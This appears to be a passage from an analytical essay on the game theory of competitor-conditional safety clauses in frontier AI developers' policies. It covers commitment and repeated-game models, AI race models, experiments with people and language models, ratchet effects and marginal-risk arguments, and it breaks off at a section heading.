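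Reputation may partly enforce the clause instead. Schelling describes commitment as attaching a penalty to breaking one's word, and the penalty must be larger than the temptation. For a developer whose rival would never respond, the temptation is 2, the difference between 6 and 4. The penalty from public embarrassment may be smaller than that. But if the developer believes that its rival will also match, it expects 2 + 4λ from relaxing first. This is less than 4 whenever λ is below ½, so no further penalty is necessary.

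Myerson thinks reputation works best when independent observers publicly judge whether someone has acted as promised. OpenAI's duty to acknowledge any adjustment to its safeguards would give such observers something to judge. Without that duty, the company could loosen them quietly.

A published clause may also speed up the response, because the company has already decided that it is allowed to respond, and it may make rivals more confident that the company expects restraint. In the stag hunt, this added confidence could change a rival's best choice. At λ = 0.25, raising the rival's estimate from 25% to 40% would be enough. Whether a sentence in a policy document shifts anyone's estimate by that much is an empirical question.

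### Promises that depend on each other

Conditional promises can be circular. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) consider two players in a prisoner's dilemma who each commit to doing whatever the other does. These commitments are consistent with both players cooperating, but also with both defecting. If one player instead commits to matching the other, and the other commits to doing the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both commitments.

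*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how cooperation can be an equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. One such program cooperates if the two texts are identical and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting anything else, because the other's program would then defect. This gives an exact meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate".

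Kalai and colleagues generalise the idea by letting each commitment depend on the other player's commitment instead of on the resulting action. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, as matching is when λ is 0.

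Kalai and colleagues' main theorem covers every finite two-player game. With a rich enough set of conditional commitments, the players can reach in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each of them at least what it could guarantee itself. Mutual defection is also one of these equilibria, so being able to make conditional commitments does not ensure cooperation. Kalai and colleagues note that the players would need a good deal of coordination, which talking beforehand could provide.

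The theorem requires commitments that execute automatically and that the other side can read perfectly. A company's safety policy has neither property, since executives interpret it when the time comes. Kalai and colleagues leave open what happens when a commitment only narrows a player's options or is only partly visible, and OpenAI's clause has both features. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to players with private information, and gives examples where conditional commitments to reveal that information achieve an efficient result that unconditional disclosure does not. Such commitments might suit developers who would show rivals evidence about their safeguards only if the rivals did the same.

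This circularity makes the choice of clause matter. Under relaxation clauses, safeguards hold until somebody relaxes, but conditional-restraint clauses have no such starting point. If two developers will each delay only on strong evidence that the other is being careful, both could delay, or both could carry on while each waits for the other. To avoid that standoff, one of them has to be careful first and show it.

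### A model of voluntary commitments

Han and colleagues apply conditional commitment to an AI race. In their model, two developers race to win a large prize, and in each round they develop either safely or unsafely. Safe development costs more and is slower, but unsafe development raises the chance of a disaster that wipes out the gains of the developer that took the risk.

Han and colleagues' model has three zones, depending on the probability of disaster. Their main simulations assume that unsafe development is 50% faster, which by their formulas puts the boundaries at about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the developers do better in total by being unsafe. Above 78%, safe behaviour spreads by itself. In between, they face a dilemma because they would do better if they were all safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads.

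Han and colleagues then let the developers make a pact before the race. The pact takes effect only if both agree, and either the partner or an outside institution can punish a developer that breaks it by slowing it down. Developers can also join and cheat, or refuse to join, which is not punished. One strategy resembles matching: it joins, develops safely with anyone else who joins, develops unsafely with anyone who refuses, and punishes anyone who cheats.

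In the lower part of the dilemma zone, this strategy becomes the most common. At a disaster probability of 60%, the pact reduces unsafe behaviour for most of the punishment strengths that Han and colleagues tried, partly because developers who refuse to join can no longer exploit careful ones. However, some cheats survive when punishment harms the punisher a lot relative to its effect.

This supports the logic of matching, but the model's conditions are favourable to it. A developer learns before the race whether its rival has joined, so it can respond to a refusal without delay. It can also slow a cheat's progress directly, which no AI company can do to another through a safety policy. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's reputation, or a legal contract, might serve instead. Their measure of social welfare is what the developers earn, so unsafe development could be very bad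 for everybody else even where it scores higher in the model.

### Developers in some other game

Matching solves a collective action problem that some developers may not face. Askell and colleagues regard it as an open question whether an AI race would produce one.

Some developers may already be in a stag hunt, as in the earlier example where relaxing alone had a payoff of only 3 and a developer had to be 67% confident that its rival would keep its restraint. Matching still helps because it limits what a developer loses if it has misjudged its rival. If both can match with a lag of 0.25, the confidence each needs falls to 22%.

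But publishing the intention to match could also reduce confidence. Jervis observes that a hunter who voices doubts about the others makes them more likely to expect him to leave his post, and so more likely to leave theirs. Rivals who read a relaxation clause learn that the developer is thinking about their possible carelessness and its own response. With these numbers, a rival's confidence could fall from 70% to 50% and still be well above 22%. A slow response would leave much less room for lost trust.

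Other developers may think that joint relaxation is the worst outcome, worse even than being the only one to hold back. Jervis calls this game Chicken. Suppose that joint relaxation gives each developer a payoff of −2 instead of 2. After a rival relaxes, a developer gets 0 by keeping its safeguards and −2 by following, so it would keep them, and its threat to match is not credible. A company is in this position if it believes that a second model without safeguards could bring about a catastrophe. If its rivals know what it believes, they can relax and expect it to keep its safeguards, even if its policy allows it to match them.

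## When reciprocity holds over time, and when a race ends it

Matching within a single period works only if a rival responds quickly. Developers that expect to compete again have another reason to keep their safeguards, because a rival can also respond in every later round.

### Grim trigger and tit-for-tat

Suppose that after each round, each developer sees exactly what the other did. A developer playing grim trigger keeps its safeguards until its rival relaxes, then relaxes in every later round. A developer playing tit-for-tat keeps its safeguards in the first round, then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

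Game theorists label each payoff in the table with a letter. T, the temptation, is what a developer gets by relaxing its safeguards alone (6). R, the reward, is the payoff from joint restraint (4), and P, the punishment, is the payoff from joint relaxation (2). S, the sucker's payoff, is what a developer gets by keeping its safeguards while its rival relaxes (0).

A developer that always keeps its safeguards against grim trigger gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). If it relaxes, it gets T once and at best P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to

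δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs used so far, this is (6 − 4)/(6 − 2), or 0.5. Restraint is an equilibrium if both developers give the next round at least half the weight of the present one.

Tit-for-tat has the same threshold with these payoffs. A developer that relaxes once and then returns to restraint gains 2 now and loses 4 in the next round, when its rival copies it, so it gains nothing overall if 4δ is at least 2, meaning δ is at least 1/2. Unlike grim trigger, under which a single lapse ends restraint for good, tit-for-tat lets developers restore it, which matters most when they misread each other.

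Greater patience can make up for a slower response, and vice versa. The first round accounts for a share 1 − δ of the total weight of all rounds, so waiting one round to respond is equivalent to a response lag λ of 1 − δ. The earlier requirement that λ be below ½ is therefore the same as requiring δ to be above ½.

A patient company can still fail this test. If it weights next round's profits at 0.95 but sees only a 70% chance that the race will continue on similar terms, its δ is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67.

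### A prize for getting ahead

If a developer that relaxes alone also wins a one-off prize, *x*, such as a large contract or a lead in automating its own research, the temptation rises from 6 to 6 + *x*, and the threshold becomes (2 + *x*)/(4 + *x*). The threshold is 0.75 at *x* = 4, which the company with a δ of 0.67 no longer meets, and 0.9 at *x* = 16.

These thresholds assume that the rival can still respond. If the lead is decisive, the leader might keep getting 6 in every round whatever its rival does. Restraint would give it only 4 a round, so restraint would be the worse choice however patient the leader is.

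Cooperation also breaks down when developers know which round is the last. Nobody can respond after that round, so both developers relax their safeguards in it. Each can foresee this, so neither gains by keeping its safeguards in the round before, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. Cooperation does not break down this way in a stag hunt, where joint restraint is an equilibrium even in the last round, or when developers can respond within that round quickly enough to keep λ below ½.

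Reciprocity suffers less if the repeated interaction ends at random, because that only lowers δ, the weight companies give to future payoffs. It is harder to sustain if companies can recognise the decisive model before they build it. Anthropic's competitor-dependent duties to delay apply only to models that could replace its researchers or sharply accelerate AI progress, which is plausibly when a lead is most likely to be decisive. Those duties would then take effect when reciprocity is weakest.

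*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a nearly winner-takes-all race, reaches a similar conclusion. Verification slows the race during development but destabilizes the final "breakout" stage. Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to deploy first. In the formula above, a winner that had to give up half of a prize of 4 would need a δ of 0.67 instead of 0.75 to prefer restraint.

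*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 4.1% chance under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research. The gap has two causes in the model: the companies compete for a prize, and each ignores the danger it imposes on the others. Removing only the competition for the prize would close more than 90% of the gap. That share falls to 65% if Gan averages over the order in which the two causes are removed, and to 44% if the initial risk is also only 25%.

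Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research and infers how strong the contest must be to make them do so, without measuring the prize itself. In the model, companies choose their research share only once, so they cannot reciprocate. When one adopts the cautious share, its rivals slow down only part of the way. The result suggests a strong pull towards racing, but it doesn't show whether a threat of retaliation could overcome that pull.

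### When disaster would end the race

A catastrophe would also end the race, and fear of one can support restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk losing all future profits.

When that risk is low compared with the profit from greater capability, permanent joint pacing cannot be an equilibrium. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and grim trigger can sustain pacing if each firm earns at least as much when both pace as when both race. This condition has no separate term for the gain from racing while the other firm paces, because each firm immediately sees the other speed up and responds before the other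 has built a lead.

One of their examples, from the middle range, shows why a firm needs to know how its rival will respond. A firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races against a rival that always races. If it instead slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, it gets 0.3396, about 1.5% less. The same slowdown is worthwhile if the rival will also pace once it has caught up.

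Companies do not see each other's unreleased models, though. In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model where capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm can build a lead before its rival notices, and at intermediate risk pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company.

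Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always promote restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop development but not restart it. If news of a stop travels too slowly, endless racing becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain. If it travels quickly, a firm loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first, and at intermediate levels of trust this can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once. Still faster news restores that equilibrium. Conditional-restraint clauses carry a similar risk, since each developer may wait for the other to be careful first.

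The same paper quotes two rare statements from executives about a joint pause. When asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit a stag hunt, although neither man risked anything by giving them.

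### Short races and long races

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, compare what reciprocity achieves in short and long races. They model the same race as in the group's later work on voluntary commitments, but without the pacts. Developers need *W* rounds of safe work to reach a prize *B*, and they share a market worth *b* in each round until then. Safe development costs *c* a round, while unsafe development is *s* times as fast but brings ruin with probability *d*. Developers can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe (playing tit-for-tat).

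In the main example, *b* is 4, *c* is 1, *s* is 1.5 and *B* is 10,000. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, far more than the market. Two safe developers then earn in proportion to *B*/2. Two unsafe developers finish sooner and earn in proportion to (1 − *d*)*sB*/2, so two safe developers earn more if *d* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*.

Safe behaviour spreads only if it is also risk-dominant, meaning that it has the higher average payoff when a rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer gets *B*/2 against a safe rival and none of the prize against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets (1 − *d*)*sB* against a safe rival and (1 − *d*)*sB*/2 against an unsafe one. Safe behaviour is therefore risk-dominant if *d* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* at 1.5, these two formulas give the boundaries of 33% and 78% mentioned earlier.

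Adding the conditionally safe strategy moves neither boundary in the short race. Against an unsafe rival, a developer using this strategy falls behind in the first round, then copies the rival and moves at the same speed, so it never catches up. Its retaliation reduces the unsafe developer's market income, but the unsafe developer still wins the whole prize.

In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round and retaliation matters much more. If nobody detects unsafe work, the model's payoffs imply that always-safe developers do better than unsafe ones only when *d* is above 64%, while conditionally safe developers do better when it is above 25%. Part of this advantage is artificial, because the payoff table leaves out the risk from conditionally safe developers' own unsafe rounds when they retaliate. Including that risk would raise their threshold to 50%, still well below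 64%.

More competitors make the problem worse in the short race, because a larger group is more likely to contain someone who is always unsafe. The pattern of competition may matter too. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models developers on networks. Unsafe behaviour became much less common when a few developers had many connections and most had few, but hardly changed on a regular grid. The study leaves out conditional strategies, so its results don't show how networks affect reciprocity. A handful of frontier companies that all compete with each other also look more like the original model than like these networks.

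### People and language models in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in such a race. Researchers paired online participants and asked each to run a company. In every round, a participant could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and unsafe development also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, but a winner who had always been unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. The risk was proportionally lower for winners who had made fewer unsafe choices.

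Of 471 recruits, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. The researchers had predicted more caution at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but participants in both groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time. At a maximum risk of 10%, participants chose it 64% of the time.

The clearest pattern was that unsafe moves tended to follow unsafe moves by the opponent. In a regression that also included race position, an unsafe move by the opponent was associated with about 2.4 times the odds of an unsafe reply, which would raise a 45% chance to 66%. This looks like tit-for-tat, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and do not claim a causal effect. In another of their regressions, which gave each pair its own baseline and allowed the factors to interact, the multiplier was only 1.3 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent reciprocity may therefore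 reflect lasting differences between pairs.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just made safe choices, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in the most complete regression, and the effect was barely statistically significant. When a player had just been unsafe and their opponent safe, the estimated effect of each step behind was to lower those odds.

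Under the experiment's payoffs, a small lead can also defeat restraint. Against an opponent who is always safe, a player can be unsafe once, stay safe afterwards and win the whole prize by half a step at little risk. Unconditional safety is therefore never an equilibrium in the researchers' model of the game. At a maximum risk of 90%, tit-for-tat is the only symmetric equilibrium, partly because a player who responds to an unsafe opponent stays half a step behind, and only winners can suffer the setback.

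*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the race with seven language models, running 60 trajectories with each. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option in 17% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22%, Claude Opus 5 in 33% and GPT-5.4-nano in 54%, compared with 56% for people. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

The AI models also differed in what predicted their choices. In statistical models of those choices and of people's, the opponent's last move carried 48% of the weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on its position. Unsafe play did not rise steadily as the number of players increased from three to five. For GPT-5-nano, the rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five.

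It is doubtful that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. In the models they tested with different descriptions of the company's executive, changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results show that reciprocity is not automatic in an AI player, but they are poor evidence of what a company would do.

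The human results do not transfer easily to AI companies either. Participants played about nine rounds for a few pounds, saw every move and risked only their own earnings. Companies have boards, regulators and reputations, and an accident at one company could harm everyone. Above all, nobody in either experiment could publish a rule before the race began, so neither experiment tested a competitor-conditional clause.

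### What a published rule can add

Rivals may expect retaliation even without a clause, so publishing one helps only if it makes them more confident that retaliation would follow. Suppose a rival plays grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always relaxes. A developer then does better by playing grim trigger too than by always relaxing if *p* exceeds 2(1 − δ)/(2δ − *x*(1 − δ)), ignoring any extra harm from the rival winning the prize. The table gives this threshold for *p*.

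| Discount factor δ | No prize | Prize of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 67% | No level is enough |
| 0.8 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 14% |

At a δ of 0.9, unstated reciprocity would probably be enough, since a developer needs little trust to hold back. At 0.6 with a prize of 4, a clause cannot help even if rivals fully believe it. A clause can make a difference between those values, such as at 0.8 with the same prize, where raising a rival's confidence from 40% to 60% would change the rival's best choice.

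A clause is most likely to raise confidence that much when past conduct is a poor guide, such as when models first cross a new danger threshold. With a relaxation clause, rivals know that the developer intends to start with its safeguards in place, which they could not infer from its readiness to retaliate. A clause could also explain how a rival that has lapsed can restore cooperation. OpenAI's clause does this only in part.

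Near the end of a race, a clearer rule can sustain restraint only if the developer can respond before a lead becomes decisive, or if the prize for taking that lead is smaller.

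## How matching can lower everyone's standard

The threat to match deters a rival that is deciding whether to relax its safeguards. But a relaxation clause also applies when a rival's safeguards were poor from the start. In that case, the clause can lead careful developers to lower their safeguards without changing the rival's behavior.

### Three developers and a newcomer

Suppose safeguards have a score from 0 to 100. Developer A is at 90, B at 80 and C at 40. A and B each have a clause that lets them drop to 5 points above their lowest-scoring rival, and safeguards are expensive enough that both drop as far as the clause allows. C has no clause.

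C releases a dangerous model, and A and B lower their safeguards to a score of 45. A newcomer then releases a similar model with safeguards that score 20, and A and B drop to 25. When the newcomer leaves the market, A and B stay at 25, because the clause allows them to lower their safeguards but doesn't require them to raise them again. They are now less careful than C, whose safeguards haven't changed. The average score of the three developers has fallen from 70 to 30, although neither A nor B broke its policy.

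Three features of the rule make this a ratchet, a process in which standards fall easily and do not rise again.

If the clauses use the lowest rival's score as the reference, one careless company can set the level for everyone with a clause, however few customers that company has. If A and B used the average of their rivals' scores instead, they would settle at 50 after C's release and at 37.5 after the newcomer's. Their scores would still fall because each company's cuts lower the average the other uses.

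The rule also lets A and B lower their standards without requiring them to raise them again. If it required them to stay 5 points above their lowest rival at all times, they would climb in steps of 5 after the newcomer left, as each tried to stay ahead of the other. They would stop at 45, because C would then be the lowest again. Only a rule that refers to their original levels would return them to 90 and 80.

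Finally, the rule has no floor. With a floor of 70, A and B would stop there after C's release, and the newcomer would make no difference.

OpenAI's clause has much the same features, although OpenAI would have to raise its safeguards again if the careless rival improved. The clause's other conditions, especially the one on overall risk, could stop safeguards from falling earlier than in the example.

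The rule does limit the decline in one way. Without C and the newcomer, A could drop to 85, which is 5 points above B, and the process would end there. B could not lower its standard because A is already more careful. Two developers that score each other accurately therefore cannot use such clauses to undercut each other, and the collapse requires someone outside the pair.

### Why the threat may not move C

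C could prevent all this by raising its own safeguards, and the case for matching depends on C wanting to do so. But C might not want to, for several reasons.

C may give little weight to the shared danger. In the payoff table, each developer values joint restraint at 2 more than joint relaxation. Suppose joint restraint spares each developer a danger worth 5 but requires safeguards that lower its payoff by 3. A company that gives the danger half as much weight counts it as 2.5, so it prefers joint relaxation by 0.5, as players do in Deadlock. With these numbers, the threat does not deter any company that gives the danger less than 60% of the weight the others do. Askell and colleagues call this factor "shared downside" and list it among those that make cooperation more likely.

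C may also benefit while A and B spend time on testing and refuse some customers' requests, because it can release a less restricted product sooner. It loses this advantage once they match its lower standard, but it then no longer stands out as the careless company, which may ease pressure from regulators and the press.

Or C may not know about A and B's clauses. A threat can affect a company's decision only if the company knows about it beforehand, and a newcomer may have chosen its safeguards without reading anyone else's policy. C might not even have existed when A and B published their clauses.

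A and B may deter each other perfectly well and still follow C down, because each can point to C's conduct as its reason.

### A race with no clauses

Competition can also lower safeguards when nobody has published a clause. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

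A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the teams' enmity. If *e* is 0, they do not care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that value exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so the added risk of disaster deters it less from cutting safety.

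If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team wins, but the runner-up limits how safe it can be. A leader ahead by Δ must choose a safety level low enough that the runner-up would not want to undercut it. That level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 has a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

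The table below gives the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when enmity is 1 and μ is 2. A μ of 2 means that the largest possible gap in capability matters twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more information both raise the risk here, with some exceptions. If teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. When enmity and μ are both low, the race can also be safer if teams know everyone's capabilities rather than only their own.

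Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect" in which each team reduces its precautions slightly until the race reaches equilibrium. This weakens the case against clauses, since a developer might have cut its safeguards without one. But the pressure in the model comes from close competitors. A careless team far behind has no effect on a leader that knows its position, whereas a clause tied to the rival with the lowest standard could allow the leader to relax because of that team. The leader in the model would gain nothing by relaxing, because the only drawback of safety is slower progress and it is already winning. Real safeguards also cost money and drive away customers, so a real leader might well relax.

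The result about information is less worrying for safety clauses than it looks, because it concerns capabilities, and a developer can publish evidence of its safeguards without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough. The model also includes only one race, so developers can't use what they learn to reward restraint or punish a lack of it, as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

A promise that depends on rivals can also reduce the pressure to race. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to this model a pledge by each firm to donate part of its profits if it wins. They suggest that the pledge bind only if every competitor signs it. If firms pledge half the prize and value the donations as highly as their own profits, their effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. With two teams, a μ of 2 and public capabilities, that cuts the risk from 42%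 to 23%. Rivals' decisions here affect whether the winner shares its profits, but don't permit anyone to weaken a safeguard.

### The marginal-risk argument

Defenders of a relaxation clause can answer that the scores in the ratchet example overstate the harm. If C's model has already made a danger available, A's safeguards no longer prevent much. The argument runs as follows:

1. The danger already exists.
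2. Our model would add only a little to it.
3. So loosening our safeguards is harmless.

The reasoning is often sound. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that a model adds minimal risk if it only copies capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and easier to estimate than total risk. But it notes that some companies have recently begun to measure risk against their competitors' models and to let themselves lower safeguards on that basis.

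Whether the danger already exists depends on which baseline the developer uses. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI, such as one with only 2023 technology, with a world that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean.

OpenAI uses both a fixed baseline and a moving one. It decides whether a model has High biological capability by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Its relaxation clause instead compares safeguards with those of current rivals, a baseline that gets worse each time somebody releases a dangerous model. An OpenAI model could therefore count as dangerous by the first comparison and need only weak safeguards by the second.

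Even a careless rival's model may not make the same danger available, because it might be harder to use, cost more or disappear after a few months. OpenAI's clause can also apply when a rival has developed a system but not released it, and a terrorist can't use such a system unless somebody steals it. The assumption that a rival has already made the danger available is strongest for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and its developer cannot recall. For other models, the developer has to compare the rival's model with its own, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

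Developers that each justify a release by arguing that their own model would add only a little risk can together create a large one. Suppose that each of ten developers has an independent 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The total chance of a catastrophe is then about 18% a year, of which the tenth developer adds only about 1.7 percentage points. If every developer applies a test that permits additions of up to 2 points, all ten pass.

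Risk accumulates faster if the test is relative. If each release is allowed to raise the existing risk by 10%, twenty releases can multiply it by 6.7. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth when developers use existing models as the baseline. Stating increases in absolute terms, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends, would slow the accumulation but not end it. The paper recommends this because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

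When each developer is very dangerous, its marginal risk is an even smaller share of the total. In a discussion under *Marginal risk is BS*, a blog post attacking the concept, one participant reasons that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another replies with a case in which three developers are each 80% likely to cause a disaster, making the total risk 99.2%. If all three stopped, the risk would be zero, but if only one stopped, it would still be 96%. Each can therefore truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 points, about a thirty-first of the total.

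The right number is 3.2 points for a developer that cannot influence the others, because that is all it can achieve by stopping. But the case for competitor-conditional clauses is that developers do influence each other. A company that defends its clause as a way to shape rivals' conduct cannot also treat that conduct as fixed when calculating the harm from using the clause. It could fairly treat a model the rival has already released as fixed, but not the rival's next model or those of other developers.

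The calculation can also become self-fulfilling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count their competitors' expected systems in the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. This promise draws attention to the total risk but does not limit it. How to measure risk in a way that reflects its accumulation across the industry is still an unsolved problem, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

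Loosening a safeguard that buys time can do harm even if attackers would eventually get the same capability from a competitor's model. Suppose that a new kind of model can find serious software flaws, and that defenders need 12 months to fix the worst of them. C's unguarded model is awkward to use, so attackers need nine months to get results from it. If A dropped its safeguards, attackers could get results from its better model in three months. They would then have nine months to exploit the flaws before defenders finished fixing them, instead of three. A comparison of the situations at the end of the year would miss this added risk, because attackers have the capability by then either way.

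Some of the safeguards OpenAI describes work this way. Its usage monitoring, for example, is meant to catch malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm, and it can be worth having even if those users would eventually succeed with another company's model.

### The criticism of OpenAI's clause and the reply

In reactions Goldman and Kahn collected in April 2025, Marcus argued that competitive pressure governs OpenAI's decisions and that the company had been eroding its promises "little by little". Tegmark accused AI companies in general of racing to build systems that nobody could control, even though they admitted the risks. Miranda Bogen, director of the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, thought it useful that OpenAI explained its reasoning publicly. But she worried about companies changing their standards just as their models approached a danger,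 and pointed out that some had released models without the safety documents they had promised.

Some of this criticism claims more than the clause says. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Their description omits the clause's conditions, including that the rival lack comparable safeguards. Marcus and Tegmark also made claims about motives, which are hard to test. The ratchet does not depend on bad motives, since A and B could both regret every step.

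The main reply, which Anthropic gives for its own policy, is that if only careful developers hold back, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI reports a second justification, that the safeguards required by the old policy were so costly that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. A strict rule may therefore have protected the public less than it appeared to.

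Kaplan's point is strong when the careless rival is also one of the fastest. But a careless rival may sell a much weaker model, and then A loses little by staying at 90. Even against a close rival, A might need to drop only to 80 to keep up, while the clause would let it drop to 45. OpenAI's conditions don't require it to show that it had to loosen its safeguards to stay competitive. Kaplan's point therefore justifies some freedom to respond, but less than the clause gives.

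Under a shared standard, no developer would have to hold back alone. OpenAI proposed a starting point for one in November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*.

### Is "more protective" a real limit?

OpenAI's duty to stay more protective than its rival is a real limit when both developers are careful, as the case of A and B without C showed, but not when the rival is at 20. The clause doesn't specify how much more protective OpenAI must be, so 21 would satisfy it as well as 25.

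The limit between careful developers holds only if they measure safeguards accurately, and safeguards have no standard score. If A has better filters and B has better protection against theft, each can sincerely believe that it is the more protective. Suppose that A and B, at 90 and 80, both overrate their own safeguards by 10 points. A drops to 75, thinking this keeps it 5 points above B, when it is really 5 points below. B then drops to 70 by the same reasoning, A to 65, and so on, even with no careless competitor involved.

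The information that OpenAI must share might expose an error of this size, but no outsider has to agree with its comparison.

The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase could be a much stronger limit, because it might forbid a drop from 90 to 45 even when a rival is at 40. It would work best if OpenAI compared each change with its original safeguards, but the clause does not specify which comparison to use. If OpenAI compared each change only with the level before it, it could make the same drop in nine cuts of 5 points and judge each one too small to matter.

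## What counts as a rival's qualifying release

The limits on how far OpenAI may lower its safeguards matter only once it decides that a rival has developed or released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI ties "high-risk" to its own thresholds but does not define the other three terms in that condition. Anthropic's clauses have similar gaps.

### Who is a rival?

OpenAI's clause covers "another frontier AI model developer". Suppose a ten-person start-up takes a model that anyone can download, trains it further on virology papers and sells the result. The start-up should count if the clause is about marginal risk, because who built the model makes no difference to an attacker, but it probably shouldn't if the clause is meant to sustain restraint among competitors, since it takes few customers from OpenAI and may never have read OpenAI's policy.

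Terrorists cannot use a secret military project's model, so the project does little to make OpenAI's safeguards against misuse pointless, but it could matter a great deal to who wins the race. Such a project matters even more for Anthropic, whose duty to delay when it leads applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. If a hidden government project is a competitor, Anthropic could almost never have that evidence. A foreign company that sells to the same customers is plainly a rival, but it may be subject to different safety laws and publish much less.

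A drafter could replace the word with a numerical threshold, such as a minimum amount of computing power used in training. California's SB-53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations. But Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* finds that training compute is an increasingly unreliable proxy for capability, although compute-based rules still have some advantages. A definition set at that level could therefore exclude a capable model that a rival trained with less compute.

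### What is a release?

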